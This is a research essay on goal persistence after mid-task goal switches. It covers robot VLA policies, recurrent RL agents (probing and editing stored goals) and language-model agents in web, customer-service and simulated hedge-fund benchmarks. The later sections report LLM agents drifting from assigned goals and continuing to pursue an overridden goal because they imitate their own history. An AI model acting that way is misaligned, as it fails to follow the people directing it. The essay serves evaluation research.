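*When Vision Overrides Language* gave three VLAs instructions that were feasible in a scene but that the policies had rarely or never practised there. They completed 20% of these tasks on average. When the experimenters removed the object that the policies had trained on in that scene, the average rose to 40%, and the share of runs in which the gripper touched the right object rose from 39% to 64%. The instructions were the same in both conditions, so the familiar object was evidently drawing the robots away from the instructed task.

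But 60% of runs failed even with that object gone. In about 24% of runs, the robot touched the right object but didn't complete the task, which looks more like incompetence. The proportions may not hold in switch tests, because these instructions applied from the start of the episode and the tasks were unfamiliar, whereas in a switch test the robot has practised B.

When the robots in that study received an unfamiliar instruction, they often completed the scene's usual task, in 79% of runs for OpenVLA-OFT and 61% for π0.5. *DeRail*'s robots seldom do this. After a switch in the CALVIN scene, far fewer runs ended with a completed wrong task, probably because all four instructions there are familiar, so the new one affects the arm even if it isn't strong enough to bring it to B. Other work supports the idea that words keep some influence. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* finds that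 altered instructions often select a different familiar behaviour, even if it is the wrong one. Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found that π0.5 and another VLA react strongly to empty instructions and to changes in direction words.

Tests in which the goal never changes also provide good evidence for incompetence. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a policy succeeded in 96.75% of ordinary LIBERO runs but in only 60.77% of runs where the arm started from an altered pose. Changing the lighting barely lowered its success rate. *LIBERO-Plus* describes the typical failure after a change in the arm's starting position as a deviation in the planned path or the final positioning, which sounds more like missing the target than doing another task.

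OpenVLA-OFT+, a version of OpenVLA-OFT that trained on varied conditions from *LIBERO-Plus*, is an informative case because it appears in both kinds of test. With altered arm positions and no switch, it succeeds in 30.3% of runs, according to leaderboard figures in *AgenticRoboRL* (2026). In *DeRail*'s switch test it averages 20.6%, about the same as the original OpenVLA-OFT at 21.9%. A policy that fails 70% of the time from an unusual pose, with a single unchanging instruction, doesn't need an old goal to explain why it fails after a switch. (The altered poses are not the ones a switch produces, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.)

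One could try to settle the matter by moving the arm away from A before asking for B. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Causeway*, did this for 71 pairs of LIBERO-Goal tasks. They observed that a robot may be unable to do a task from the state a previous task left, even though it does the task reliably from the usual start. Three VLAs completed 3–26% of the new tasks after an ordinary switch, and 47–65% when the method first steered the arm towards a pose from which the new task was familiar. Wang and colleagues treat the problem as one of access to the new task. The improvement fits that view, but it fits attraction equally well, because the same movement takes the gripper away from A's object.

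*DeRail* comes closer to separating the explanations by using 42 unusual starting poses in LIBERO-Goal. In each pose, the gripper is fairly close to the demonstrated routes for all ten tasks, but distinctly closer to a few. The runs have no A phase and no switch. The experimenters gave each policy all ten instructions from every pose, making 420 runs per policy. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 25.5% of its runs, π0 in 30.2% and π0.5 in 74.0%.

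Because of how *DeRail* chose these poses, at most three of the ten tasks can be within 3 cm of the closest one. A robot that could do only those tasks would score up to 30%, roughly what OpenVLA-OFT and π0 scored, and that would be strong evidence of attraction. But a robot that did every task 30% of the time would get the same score, which would point to general trouble with unusual poses. *DeRail* doesn't report separate success rates for the nearby tasks, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. The result for π0.5 is clearer, because even if it always succeeded at the three nearest tasks, it must also have succeeded in about 63% of runs with the other seven. A somewhat biased pose alone therefore isn't enough to make it fail.

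Results for individual task pairs also suggest that attraction to A is probably not the only cause of failure, since the outcome depends heavily on B. *DeRail* trained a policy further on its own successful switches and then tested all the CALVIN pairs, with 20 runs each. Switches to the pink block failed in all 60 runs, whether the first task was the red block, the blue block or the button. Switches between the red block and the button succeeded in 65–70% of runs. The extra training may have worsened the failures with the pink block, since a policy that seldom succeeds with it collects few examples to learn from.

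Incompetence can't fully explain the failures either. *DeRail*'s correction method, which pushes the arm's movements away from what the policy would do for competing tasks, raised π0.5's success rate on B from 5.8% to 54.6% on the same saved states without retraining. B was therefore physically possible in at least half of those runs, and the policy's predictions contained enough information about B to complete it.

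Each explanation seems to account for some of the failures. Attraction is well supported for OpenVLA-OFT when it is close to an object and has no useful instruction. Nobody has yet measured how much each contributes to failures after a switch between two well-practised tasks.

Two further controls would help a great deal in explaining why the robot fails. One is to instruct it to lift the red block, the first task, from the saved states. *DeRail* prepared for this test but doesn't report results. If π0.5 can lift the red block from a pose where it almost never lifts the blue one, the pose hasn't disabled it. The other control is to delete the red block at the moment of the switch and leave the arm where it is. If success with the blue block then rises from 5.8% to near its ordinary level, the red block was drawing the robot away, but if success hardly changes, the robot couldn't get to the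 blue block from that position.

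## Agents with memory: does the hidden state hold the first goal?

The robots in *DeRail* often failed to switch to the new goal even though they had no memory that could have held the old one. An agent with a recurrent network can store the old goal in its hidden state. In the main switch test on such an agent, Stooke and colleagues (2021) changed the goals of their XLand agents mid-episode. The agents scored almost the same whether or not they kept their memory.

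### The XLand goal change

An XLand goal is a condition the agent must make true and keep true, such as being near a purple sphere. The agent earns a point for every step on which the condition holds. Stooke and colleagues took 500 single-condition tasks from their test set and had the other players stand still so that they couldn't interfere.

Each run lasted 1,350 steps. The agent pursued one goal for the first 450 steps, and the experimenters ignored its score for that part. They then gave it a different goal for the remaining 900 steps, the length of a normal episode. In training, the agent's goal had never changed partway through an episode.

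As a memory-cleared control, Stooke and colleagues ran the same agent but reset its internal state when the goal changed, as if a new episode had begun. They also ran an agent that took random actions. The agent that kept its memory scored "almost exactly the same" as the one with the reset, and the researchers concluded that it was robust to goal changes.

The comparison isolates the effect of memory, like the comparison between 60% and 50% in the earlier constructed example, but it doesn't measure the effect of the situation. If standing beside the purple sphere makes the agent linger there, it will linger with or without its memory, and the two scores will still match.

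There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 that changes the goal input of a recurrent game-playing agent mid-episode, so the XLand result is still the most direct evidence.

### A memory that never receives the goal

The design of the XLand agent makes the result less surprising. Its memory is an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, which receives what the agent observes but not its goal. A separate part of the network turns the goal into a list of numbers and uses them to pick out the relevant information from the LSTM's output. The agent then chooses an action based on that selection. In symbols, with o for the observation:

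m_t = f(m_{t−1}, o_t)

a_t ~ π(a | m_t, g_t)

The goal g appears only in the second line. The part of the network that uses g has no memory, so it retains no information about goal A after the goal changes to B. Stooke and colleagues chose this design so that they could compute what the agent would do under another goal without replaying the whole episode. They suggest that the design is also "arguably" why the agent adapts so easily to a change of goal.

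Training may have helped too. Many training goals offered alternatives, such as holding a purple sphere *or* standing near a yellow one. At every step, the network estimated the value of each alternative from the same memory and could shift towards the better one. So the agent probably had plenty of practice at changing its target, even though the goal input never changed in training.

The LSTM could still infer A from what the agent has seen. If the agent has spent 300 steps next to a purple sphere, its memory contains a long record of purple spheres. But training did little to reinforce acting on that inference, because the input always included the correct goal.

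Many recurrent agents feed the goal into the memory along with everything else:

m_t = f(m_{t−1}, o_t, g_t)

This kind of network can store the goal directly, and the XLand result is weak evidence about it. The architecture plausibly made the difference, but this is a guess because the goal-change experiment didn't compare the two designs. Training the same agent with each design and switching its goal mid-episode would test this.

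The result does suggest that two possible problems did little to hurt the performance of the agent with its memory intact. That agent started on the new goal with a record that the episode was already well under way, since Stooke and colleagues found that the LSTM's output shows whether it is early in the episode, as well as whether the agent is holding an object. The agent also spent its last 450 steps beyond the length of any training episode.

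### What equal averages can hide

The almost equal scores are good evidence that carried-over memory did not cause a large and lasting drop in performance on these tasks. Smaller or rarer effects could easily go unnoticed.

Suppose an agent normally takes 100 steps to satisfy B and then keeps it satisfied for the remaining 800. If it first keeps pursuing A for 15 steps, or two seconds of play, its score drops from 800 to 785, less than 2%. If it switches promptly in 495 of 500 tasks but pursues A until the end in the other five, its average score drops by about 1%. Someone who wanted the agent to stop immediately might care a lot about either failure.

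Chance variation could hide both. If scores run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.4 across tasks, and the two sets of 500 runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in average score is about ±0.05. Comparing the two versions task by task would narrow the interval, but probably not enough to detect five bad runs.

Persistence may also have been undetectable in some of the 500 tasks, because an agent that stays by a purple sphere can get full marks for seeing a yellow cube if the cube is already in view.

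As in the constructed example, remembering A could also have hurt the agent's performance about as much as knowing the layout helped it, since the agent had 450 steps to learn the layout before the switch. Or both effects may have been small because the agent found most objects quickly. The average alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

An agent that stores its goal but overwrites it promptly, like the copier described earlier, would also score the same with and without a reset. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) measures reward separately from the network's encoding of the environment's state, because an agent can earn reward through a shortcut without learning to track that state. Its agents steer a hidden automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states as symbols arrive. The agent sees every symbol but has to work out the machine's current state from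 the history.

### An agent that averages its goals

A small invented example shows what a score can miss and what better tests would find. The *averager* keeps one number, h, in memory. Its goal input is +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 when the input is blank. At each step it updates h:

h_t = 0.9 × h_{t−1} + 0.1 × (goal input)

It heads for A if h is positive and for B if h is negative. After a long spell of pursuing A, h is very close to +1. If the goal then changes to B, the memory t steps later is

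h_t = 2 × 0.9^t − 1

which is +0.06 after six steps and −0.04 after seven. The averager therefore takes six more steps towards A before it turns. During those steps it has a persistent goal state. Even if it has to walk back the same distance, it loses only about a dozen steps out of 900, so its XLand score would hardly change.

With 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the turn would come at step 69. The first goal lasts longer when the memory changes more slowly, and in a real network, training determines how quickly it changes.

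The table shows what the averager does if a tester interferes with its memory or its input:

| What the tester does after the A phase | Value of h at that point | What the averager does next |
|---|---|---|
| Gives B, keeps the memory | +1 | Takes six more steps towards A, then turns |
| Gives B, resets the memory | 0 | Turns at once |
| Gives B, inserts memory from a run under B | −1 | Turns at once |
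| Blanks the goal input | +1 | Keeps heading for A |
| Gives B for five steps, then blanks the input | +0.18 | Keeps heading for A |
| Gives B for ten steps, then blanks the input | −0.30 | Keeps heading for B |

The fifth row would worry a supervisor most. The user asks for B and removes the instruction moments later, and the agent keeps pursuing A while the input stays blank. In an ordinary switch test, the same agent would show only a short delay.

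### Resetting the memory, and what else the reset erases

A tester who resets a real agent's memory erases everything in it, and much of that may be useful for B.

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) shows how much an agent's memory can contain. The agents find their way to a target without vision. The experimenters let one agent travel from a starting point to a target, then transplanted its memory into a second agent. The second agent did far better on the same trip than without the transplant, and it took shortcuts past the first agent's detours. The experimenters could also recover a detailed map of the free space from the memory.

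The transplant also helped on the return trip from the target to the starting point. So memory formed while pursuing one goal can be very useful for another, and an agent that loses that memory at a switch may be slower to reach B for reasons unrelated to A.

Carrying memory between steps helps less when the agent can see everything. *HRM-Agent* (Dang and Rawlinson, 2025) trained a small recurrent network to reach a goal in mazes whose doors open and close at random. One version carried its recurrent state from step to step, and the other started each step from a random vector. Both reached the goal in about 99% of episodes. The agent sees the whole maze, including the goal, at every step, so the reset version could work out a new route each time.

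Dang and Rawlinson suggest that the carried state contains part or all of the planned path, and they find evidence that the network reuses earlier computation. A first goal could also survive this way, because a network that never stores "go to A" could still store the route to A and follow it until it replans. Their experiments changed the doors but not the goal, so they don't show how quickly the network drops a route that leads to the wrong place.

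Their reset version had learned to manage without memory. Resetting an agent that trained *with* memory is more disruptive, because its memory has usually been blank only at the start of an episode, before it picked anything up. Having a blank memory while holding a cube is unfamiliar, so the agent may perform badly whatever its goal. A tester can check for this by resetting the memory and giving the agent goal A again.

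The same control works for agents whose memory is text. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language-model agents that manage stocks, includes runs where the experimenters cleared the agent's context when the goal switched but kept its portfolio.

### Transplanting a memory formed under B

A tester can avoid erasing the map by using the better comparison mentioned earlier, a memory from the same route under a different goal. This takes four steps:

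1. Run the agent under A up to the switch point. Save the state of the world and the agent's memory, m_A, along with everything it observed and did.
2. Feed the same observations and actions to a second copy of the agent with B as its goal input throughout. Ignore the actions it would have chosen. Save its memory, m_B.
3. Restore the world to the switch point and give B to one agent with m_A and another with m_B.
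4. Repeat this many times and compare how often the two agents pursue A.

For the averager, m_A is +1 and m_B is −1, and the swap removes the six-step delay.

The XLand agent's LSTM never receives the goal, so the same observations always produce the same hidden state. We can tell from this design, without running the test, that the two memories would be identical.

That doesn't settle whether the XLand agent's memory contains clues about A, because the forced replay gives both copies the same clues. A tester could instead use runs in which the agent chose its own actions under B and happened to reach nearly the same place. But the agent would have taken a different route and seen different things in those runs, so an effect of the transplant could come from the map rather than the goal. The forced replay also has a drawback, because the network never trained on receiving goal B while its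 recorded actions lead to A, so m_B may be an odd memory.

Swaps in both directions would give the most convincing result. If m_A makes the agent linger over A when its goal input is B, and m_B makes it linger over B when its goal input is A, then general confusion wouldn't explain the pattern.

### Blanking the goal input

A switch gives the agent a new goal that competes with any goal stored in its hidden state. Blanking the goal input removes that competition, so a weak trace of the first goal is more likely to be detectable.

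However, a network has usually not been trained on a blank goal, and no input is truly neutral. Given a row of zeros, the agent may wander or head for whatever it pursued most often in training, so going to A could just be its default. The tester should therefore blank the input after a period with goal A and also after a period with goal B, with the environment in the same state each time. An agent that goes to A in both cases has a default. If it goes to whichever goal it had before the blank, its memory contains something about the goal.

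Blanking the input at the switch point tests only whether the agent stored A. Giving the agent B for one, five or twenty steps before blanking the input shows how long B takes to replace A. It takes seven steps in the averager and one in the copier.

### Reading the goal out of memory

Behaviour reveals a stored goal only when it wins. To see a goal that loses, a tester can look inside the memory with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that tries to predict something from the numbers in a network. For goal k it computes a score

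w_k · m

by multiplying each number in the memory m by a learned weight and adding up the results. The prediction is the goal with the highest score. The tester trains the probe on runs with one fixed goal, then applies it to the memory at every step after a switch and plots how strongly it indicates A and B.

The averager is one case where the plot can be misread. Twenty steps after the switch, its h is −0.76, while h in an agent that has pursued B all along is −1. A researcher with a sensitive probe could tell the two apart and correctly conclude that the memory still contains A. But the averager turned toward B 13 steps earlier, and with B still in the input, the trace of A no longer affects its behavior.

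A probe can also predict the goal from a memory that doesn't store the goal input. An agent pursuing A is usually near A, so any record of its surroundings predicts its goal. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, the agents' maps depend on the navigation goal, so a probe could identify the goal from what an agent remembers about the walls.

The usual safeguard is to train a second probe on the current observation alone. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, which studied an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can't pull them. The agent was a recurrent network whose memory has the same layout as the board. For each square, they trained probes to predict whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and which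 way the agent would push a box off it. Probes on the memory did far better than probes on the board alone, so the network had computed information about its future moves that wasn't plain from the board.

*Searching for Goals* reports the opposite outcome for a transformer agent with a buffer of past observations, playing Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft. Probes predicted the agent's likely goals accurately from its internal activity, but probes on the raw observation did just as well, since the agent's surroundings and inventory often make the best next move obvious. The study concludes that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals. That may be slightly too strong, because a stored goal can barely improve the prediction when the observation already reveals the likely goal, so the test could miss one.

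A switch test can avoid this by using states that suit both goals equally well. If the agent is halfway between A and B with both in view, its current observation doesn't indicate which one it has been pursuing, so that information can only come from its memory.

### Editing what the probe found

Even a goal that only memory can reveal may do nothing. The network may have stored it for some other purpose, or may simply not have got round to overwriting it. The remaining step is to change the stored information and see whether behaviour follows. With the goal input fixed at B, the tester weakens the direction in memory that stands for A and strengthens the one for B:

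m′ = m − c × w_A + c × w_B

where c sets the size of the edit. If residual pursuit of A disappears, the trace was probably causing it. The tester should also make the opposite edit in an agent that has only ever had B, to see whether adding A produces pursuit of A. A random edit of the same size is a necessary control, because any large disturbance might stop the agent from reaching A.

Bush and colleagues made similar edits to their Sokoban agent's plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route. They also edited one square at the start of the long route, adding a direction that led onto it. The agent solved the level by the long route in 90–99% of cases when the choice was about its own path, and in 56–81% when it was about a box's path, depending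 on which layer they edited. With random directions, the averages were 28–34% and 4–32%.

These results are strong evidence that the plans in memory steer the agent. They aren't evidence of a persistent goal, because the edits changed the route but left the targets in place. The experimenters also repeated the "never" edit at every step, so we can't tell whether the memory would have kept the altered plan on its own.

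Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, tested more directly what the memory carries. In a similar Sokoban network, they identified 59 *path channels*, parts of the hidden state that represent future moves. They then erased the values these channels carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute them from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels.

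A selective reset avoids much of the trouble with a full one. If a tester could find the channels that hold a goal, they could erase only those channels and leave the map intact.

Taufeeque and colleagues also show why a good prediction isn't enough. They measured how often an edit made the network take a chosen action instead of the one it was about to take:

| What they edited | Box movements | Agent movements |
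|---|---|---|
| Path channels | 86.3% | 53.2% |
| Directions found by earlier probes | 82.5% | 20.7% |

They explain that the probes had put weight on both channels that carry the plan and channels that only correlate with it. The agent-movement channels score lower because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

Some path channels store moves that the agent will make later. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second move well in advance, and the matching short-term channel becomes active only after the first move is over. A tester who edited the long-term channel and watched only the next action might see no effect and wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't use the information. The equivalent in a switch test would be the robot that puts the bowl in the sink and then goes back to the oven.

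### Editable targets without memory

A successful edit doesn't by itself show that the agent remembers anything. One network plays a maze game in which it must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before it can reach a gem. It processes one image at a time and keeps no information between steps, but a probe on its inner layers can identify the current target very reliably. Raising all the activity in one layer by the same amount can send the agent to the green key instead of the blue one.

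The network changes targets by itself as the game goes on. When the blue key disappears from the maze, the activity around its old position changes, and the agent heads for the green key. We can read and edit the agent's goal, but the goal doesn't persist because the agent recomputes its target from every new image.

The edit in a switch test must therefore apply to what the agent carries over, such as an LSTM's hidden state between two steps, and the tester should make it once. If a single edit keeps the agent on a new course for many steps, the memory is preserving the goal. If the effect vanishes at the next step, the network is probably working out its goal afresh each time. (An edit also shows more when it stays within the range of values that the memory normally takes. Beyond that range, the agent's response may reveal only that the tester can push it around.)

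### Goals that stay in the weights

*Searching for Goals* tried to steer the Craftax agent towards other goals by editing its internal activity using the probes' directions, but the agent didn't pursue them.

They had more success changing the agent's weights. They trained copies of the agent further with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows. They then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Replacing between 500 and 50,000 of the original's 5 million weights was enough for it to do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy.

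The study interprets this as evidence of partly retargetable reflexes. A few weights may strengthen the agent's response to a nearby cow, much as the habit-follower responds to its position. The study found no general planning mechanism that a tester could direct at any chosen goal. This interpretation fits the evidence, but the study calls its results inconclusive on whether the agent has goal information that people could use to control it. An agent could also plan in a way that neither linear probes nor small transplants of weights would reveal.

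A tester who saw the altered agent chase cows after a switch could easily mistake this preference in its weights for a first goal stored in its hidden state.

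## Language-model agents, whose first goal stays in the text

A language-model agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly. In each call, the program sends the model a text, and the model replies with an action, such as clicking a link or buying shares. The program carries out the action, adds it and its result to the text, and sends the longer text in the next call. The text usually opens with a *system prompt*, in which a developer sets out the agent's role and rules. Messages from the user come after it.

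In the agents covered so far, a tester could replace the goal input g and leave the memory m alone. In a language-model agent, g and m are parts of the same text. A user who changes the goal normally adds a message, so the message that gave goal A stays in the text, along with the record of what the agent did while pursuing A. A tester therefore has to check whether A still affects the agent's behavior, since A will be in memory either way.

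Suppose an agent has run ten searches for the cheapest flight to Lisbon when its user writes, "Make it Porto." The agent then runs another Lisbon search. It may have reread the first message and acted on it. It may be repeating its earlier actions, since a model that learned by predicting text will tend to follow ten Lisbon searches with an eleventh. Or it may have misjudged which instruction takes priority, perhaps because Lisbon came from the system prompt and Porto only from the user. The search may also be sensible, if flying to Lisbon and taking a train is the cheapest way to reach Porto.

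Clearing the whole history would remove the first three causes at once, along with any finished work worth reusing. The published tests change the text in different ways and together separate some of these causes.

### Requests that change during a web task

Zou and colleagues built their benchmark, InterruptBench, from 165 tasks on copies of five kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a map. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a faulty first request and a later message that corrects it. An *addition* supplies a missing detail, a *revision* corrects a wrong one, and a *retraction* withdraws an unnecessary requirement. The researchers checked by hand that the agent couldn't get the right answer without the message.

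The researchers first let the agent work on the faulty request without interruption. Then they replayed the first 60% of its actions, inserted the message and let the agent continue. They tested six models, all from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to newer models.

After an addition, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of the tasks within 10 actions and 55% within 30. Over the same range, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from roughly 40% to 44%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33% to 38%. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral models reached 30%, 26% and 23% within 30 actions. Agents that succeeded usually did so soon after the message, and tripling the number of actions added only about five points.

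The uninterrupted runs serve as the baseline, scored against the corrected request. From the paper's counts of paired outcomes, the success rates for the strongest and weakest models come to:

| Type of update | Opus 4.5, no update | Opus 4.5, updated | Mistral Large 3, no update | Mistral Large 3, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13% | 55% | 8% | 22% |
| Revision | 2% | 54% | 2% | 18% |
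| Retraction | 30% | 52% | 13% | 19% |

The baseline agent never receives the message. Its low scores confirm that the message was necessary, but they don't measure how much receiving it late hurts performance. Measuring that requires a run in which the agent gets the complete request from the start, and neither the main experiments nor the appendices include one. The late message lowers Opus's score by about 5 points if it would complete 60% of the full requests from a fresh start, and by about 25 points if it would complete 80%.

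These updates also amend a request instead of replacing it. The corrected request combines the first message with the second, so an agent that ignored the first would usually fail. Most of the agent's reasons for its original goal still hold, so it should abandon little. Revisions come closest to a switch from A to B, because they contradict something the agent is already acting on.

One of the paper's examples shows how an old detail can persist outside the text. The agent was comparing walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University when the user asked to start the trip at Randyland instead. In the failed run, the map's "From" box still contained the old starting point, and the agent reported times for the old route. A half-completed form can preserve a first goal, as a gripper on an oven door does, even if the agent has read and understood the new message.

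Opus, though, did better with later additions, completing 47% of tasks when the addition came 20% of the way through and 57% when it came at 80%. The robots in *DeRail* did far worse after later switches, perhaps because a web page is easier to leave than an oven door. Zou and colleagues report that smaller models get worse with later updates, but the evidence is shaky. Haiku's scores at 40%, 60% and 80% are identical to DeepSeek's on every website, and its 28% at the 60% mark conflicts with the 38% in the main results. This looks like a copying error. Without Haiku, the claim rests mainly on DeepSeek's decline from 30% to 24%.

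### What the updates cost

Zou and colleagues also counted the tokens (short pieces of text) that each model wrote. With an addition, Opus wrote 138 more tokens per task than in the baseline (8%), and Haiku wrote 1,699 more (44%). The average number of actions changed by less than one for every model. Haiku's increase was largest, at about 2,600 tokens, on tasks it failed both with and without the update.

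The paper concludes that the extra work an update causes is mainly deliberation, and that successful agents often reuse their earlier work. The action counts may not support the second claim. In the retraction tests, Opus's uninterrupted runs averaged 20.2 actions, so the update should have arrived after about 12. Its interrupted runs averaged 12.1 actions, which leaves almost none after the update, unless the count begins there. If it does, a difference near zero between interrupted and uninterrupted runs means that the agent took about as many actions after the update as in a whole uninterrupted run, which looks more like starting again than reusing earlier work.

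### Acknowledging a new goal without carrying it out

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tests customer-service agents on 315 tasks in banking, air travel and retail. A simulated customer works through a list of goals, such as unlocking a card and then disputing a charge. For each change of goal, the benchmark counts the turns until the agent acknowledges the new goal, until it first uses a relevant tool, and until it achieves the goal. This useful separation resembles the one described earlier between first departure, first match and completion.

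The headline "recovery rate" counts an agent as recovered if it acknowledges the new goal at some point and doesn't transfer the customer to a human. On the newly written airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92% of goal changes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79%. But Claude had the higher task score, 70% against GPT-4o's 60%, on a scale that gives partial credit for actions, policy compliance and information.

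Many of these changes also come at natural breaks, such as after the agent has resolved the previous request or when it asks whether there is anything else. In the paper's sample conversation, the customer asks for both the card and the dispute in the first message, so an agent can complete both without abandoning either goal.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap between recognising a goal and acting on it. Their agents manage a simulated hedge fund and can buy stocks in either the most profitable companies or those with the lowest carbon emissions. The simulation comes from *Technical Report*, the 2025 goal-drift study mentioned earlier. That study found that several agents drifted from their assigned goal over long runs, and it identified pattern-matching as the main cause.

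Menon and colleagues measure drift as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

which is 0 if all the money serves the current goal and 1 if it all serves the other one.

In the goal-switching test, the system prompt contains both goals from the start. The agent must minimise emissions until the fund's total falls below 100 million tonnes a quarter, then immediately switch to maximising profit. The first phase lasts 16 or 32 steps and the second lasts 10. Nobody tells the agent when the total has fallen far enough or gives it a new instruction, so the test measures whether the agent notices that the condition is met and carries out the rest of the plan.

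GPT-4o-mini often failed to detect the goal switch. After a 32-step first phase, it was still recommending low-emission stocks two steps into the second. The newer models consistently identified the second goal, and most had low drift by the end. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the main exceptions. Sonnet's "thinking" mode, which adds reasoning before each action, didn't fix its drift in the 32-step test.

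In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini managed the fund through the first phase and ten steps beyond it, then another model took over with the whole history. When the first phase lasted 16 steps, only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode consistently reached zero drift within ten steps, and when it lasted 32, only GPT-5.1 did. Most of the others named the right goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but kept the low-emission stocks the fund already held. In one ordinary switching run, Qwen described two holdings as prime candidates for sale, then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders".

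Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift because the system prompt explicitly tells the agent to reallocate existing investments. The agent has certainly failed to follow the prompt. But if it spends every new dollar on B, it has redirected in an important sense, and what remains of A is mostly the investments it already holds.

The portfolio could also explain part of the effect of a longer first phase. Suppose an agent invests $10 million at every step and never sells. After 16 steps on emissions and 10 on profit, it has $160 million in the old stocks and $100 million in the new ones, a drift of 0.62. With 32 steps on emissions instead of 16, the drift is 0.76. The agent responds to the second goal equally promptly in both cases, but it holds more of the old stocks after the longer first phase.

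Results from a second simulation fit this explanation. The agent orders an emergency room queue by medical need until its goal changes to ordering patients by whether they have insurance. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after the change, only Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking failed to recover fully. Menon and colleagues suggest this task is easier because it has fewer tools and a simpler choice of actions. The agent also has less to undo, because doctors keep removing patients from the queue.

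### When the first instruction disappears

The goal-reversal test is closer to an ordinary switch. An agent spends 15 steps maximising profit. The experimenters then rewrite the original system prompt to make the agent's goal minimising emissions, and the agent continues for 10 more steps. The rewrite removes the instruction for A from the text but leaves the agent's earlier reasoning and trades.

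A run counts as a success if the agent's average drift from the *old* goal exceeds 0.8 over the last ten steps. GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently kept seeking profit, while Sonnet with thinking usually switched. Very few runs fell between the two goals. These failures therefore differed from those in the goal-switching test, where agents named the second goal but only partly acted on it.

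The text no longer contained the old instruction, so rereading it can't explain why Qwen and Sonnet continued. They could have been imitating their earlier trades, or inferring from those trades what the fund wanted. The portfolio alone probably wasn't the cause, because in the published transcript Sonnet also puts its new budget into the two stocks with the highest forecast growth.

However, the agent can't tell from the text that its goal has changed. It sees a system prompt about emissions followed by 15 steps in which it apparently ignored that prompt. Sonnet in thinking mode naturally concluded, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!", and sold its high-emission stocks. The test therefore measures how an agent handles a conflict between its instructions and its past actions. An agent could be good at this and bad at handling a user who openly changes their mind, or vice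 versa.

The experimenters also sent messages throughout the run that argued against the current goal. In the second phase, these messages pushed the agent back towards profit. Running the experiment without them would show whether the earlier trades alone keep Qwen and Sonnet on the old goal.

The best evidence that agents imitate a history comes from a test with no change of instruction. The system prompt asks for profit throughout, and messages from stakeholders press for lower emissions. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted towards low-emission stocks and the other models hardly drifted at all. But when the others took over from GPT-4o-mini after a run in which it had drifted, Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking generally made the drift worse. An agent that only failed to sell its inherited stocks would not do that. Both models were buying more stocks for a goal that appeared in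 the earlier actions and the pressure messages but not in their instructions. (All the takeovers used a single GPT-4o-mini run, so another history might produce a weaker effect.)

A further test checked whether models prioritized the system prompt or the user. The system prompt gave profit as the goal, and a user message directly after it gave low emissions as the goal, with no earlier trades and no pressure. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen followed it the next most often, while the Gemini models and Sonnet without thinking mostly followed the user.

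Many developers want the system prompt to outrank the user. If the system prompt sets A and the user later asks for B, an agent that keeps pursuing A may be doing what its developer intended, and it would be wrong to score that as a failure to switch. The simplest fix is to send both goals from the same source. But the system prompt's priority doesn't fully explain Qwen's behavior. Qwen followed the system prompt in this test but ignored the rewritten one in the reversal test, where its own history favored the other goal.

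### Controls for a text history

A tester can edit text far more precisely than the hidden state of a recurrent network. The tester can start several continuations under B from the switch point, as with a saved simulator state, and give each one a different version of the history.

| Change to the history before the agent continues under B | What a drop in pursuit of A would suggest |
|---|---|
| Delete the instruction for A, keep the earlier actions | The agent was acting on the old instruction |
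| Keep the instruction for A, replace the earlier actions with neutral ones | The agent was imitating or drawing inferences from its actions |
| Keep both, add a note from the developer that B replaces A | The agent had misjudged which instruction had priority |
| Replace the history with a summary written for someone doing B | Something in the old history was keeping the agent on A |
| Keep only B and a description of the current state | The same, but the agent may also lose useful information |

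Suppose an agent pursues A in 30% of runs when it has its full history. That rate falls to 26% if the tester deletes the old instruction, 10% if the tester replaces the earlier actions, and 5% if the tester does both. In this invented example, the earlier actions affect the agent much more than the instruction does. The remaining 5% must come from the environment or from habits in the model's weights, since nothing else from the A phase is left.

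As in the reversal test, deleting the instruction can leave the agent with a record that makes no sense under its apparent goal. A neutral remark that the goal has just changed, with no mention of A, would help explain the mismatch. The tester should add the same remark to every version of the history so that it can't cause a difference between them.

Neutral actions must also match the state of the environment. If the history contains only price checks but the fund is full of oil shares, the agent may waste effort working out who bought them. The tester could say that a previous manager bought them, or choose tasks whose first phase is only reading. The neutral history should be about as long as the original, because Menon and colleagues saw more drift after longer runs and couldn't be sure why.

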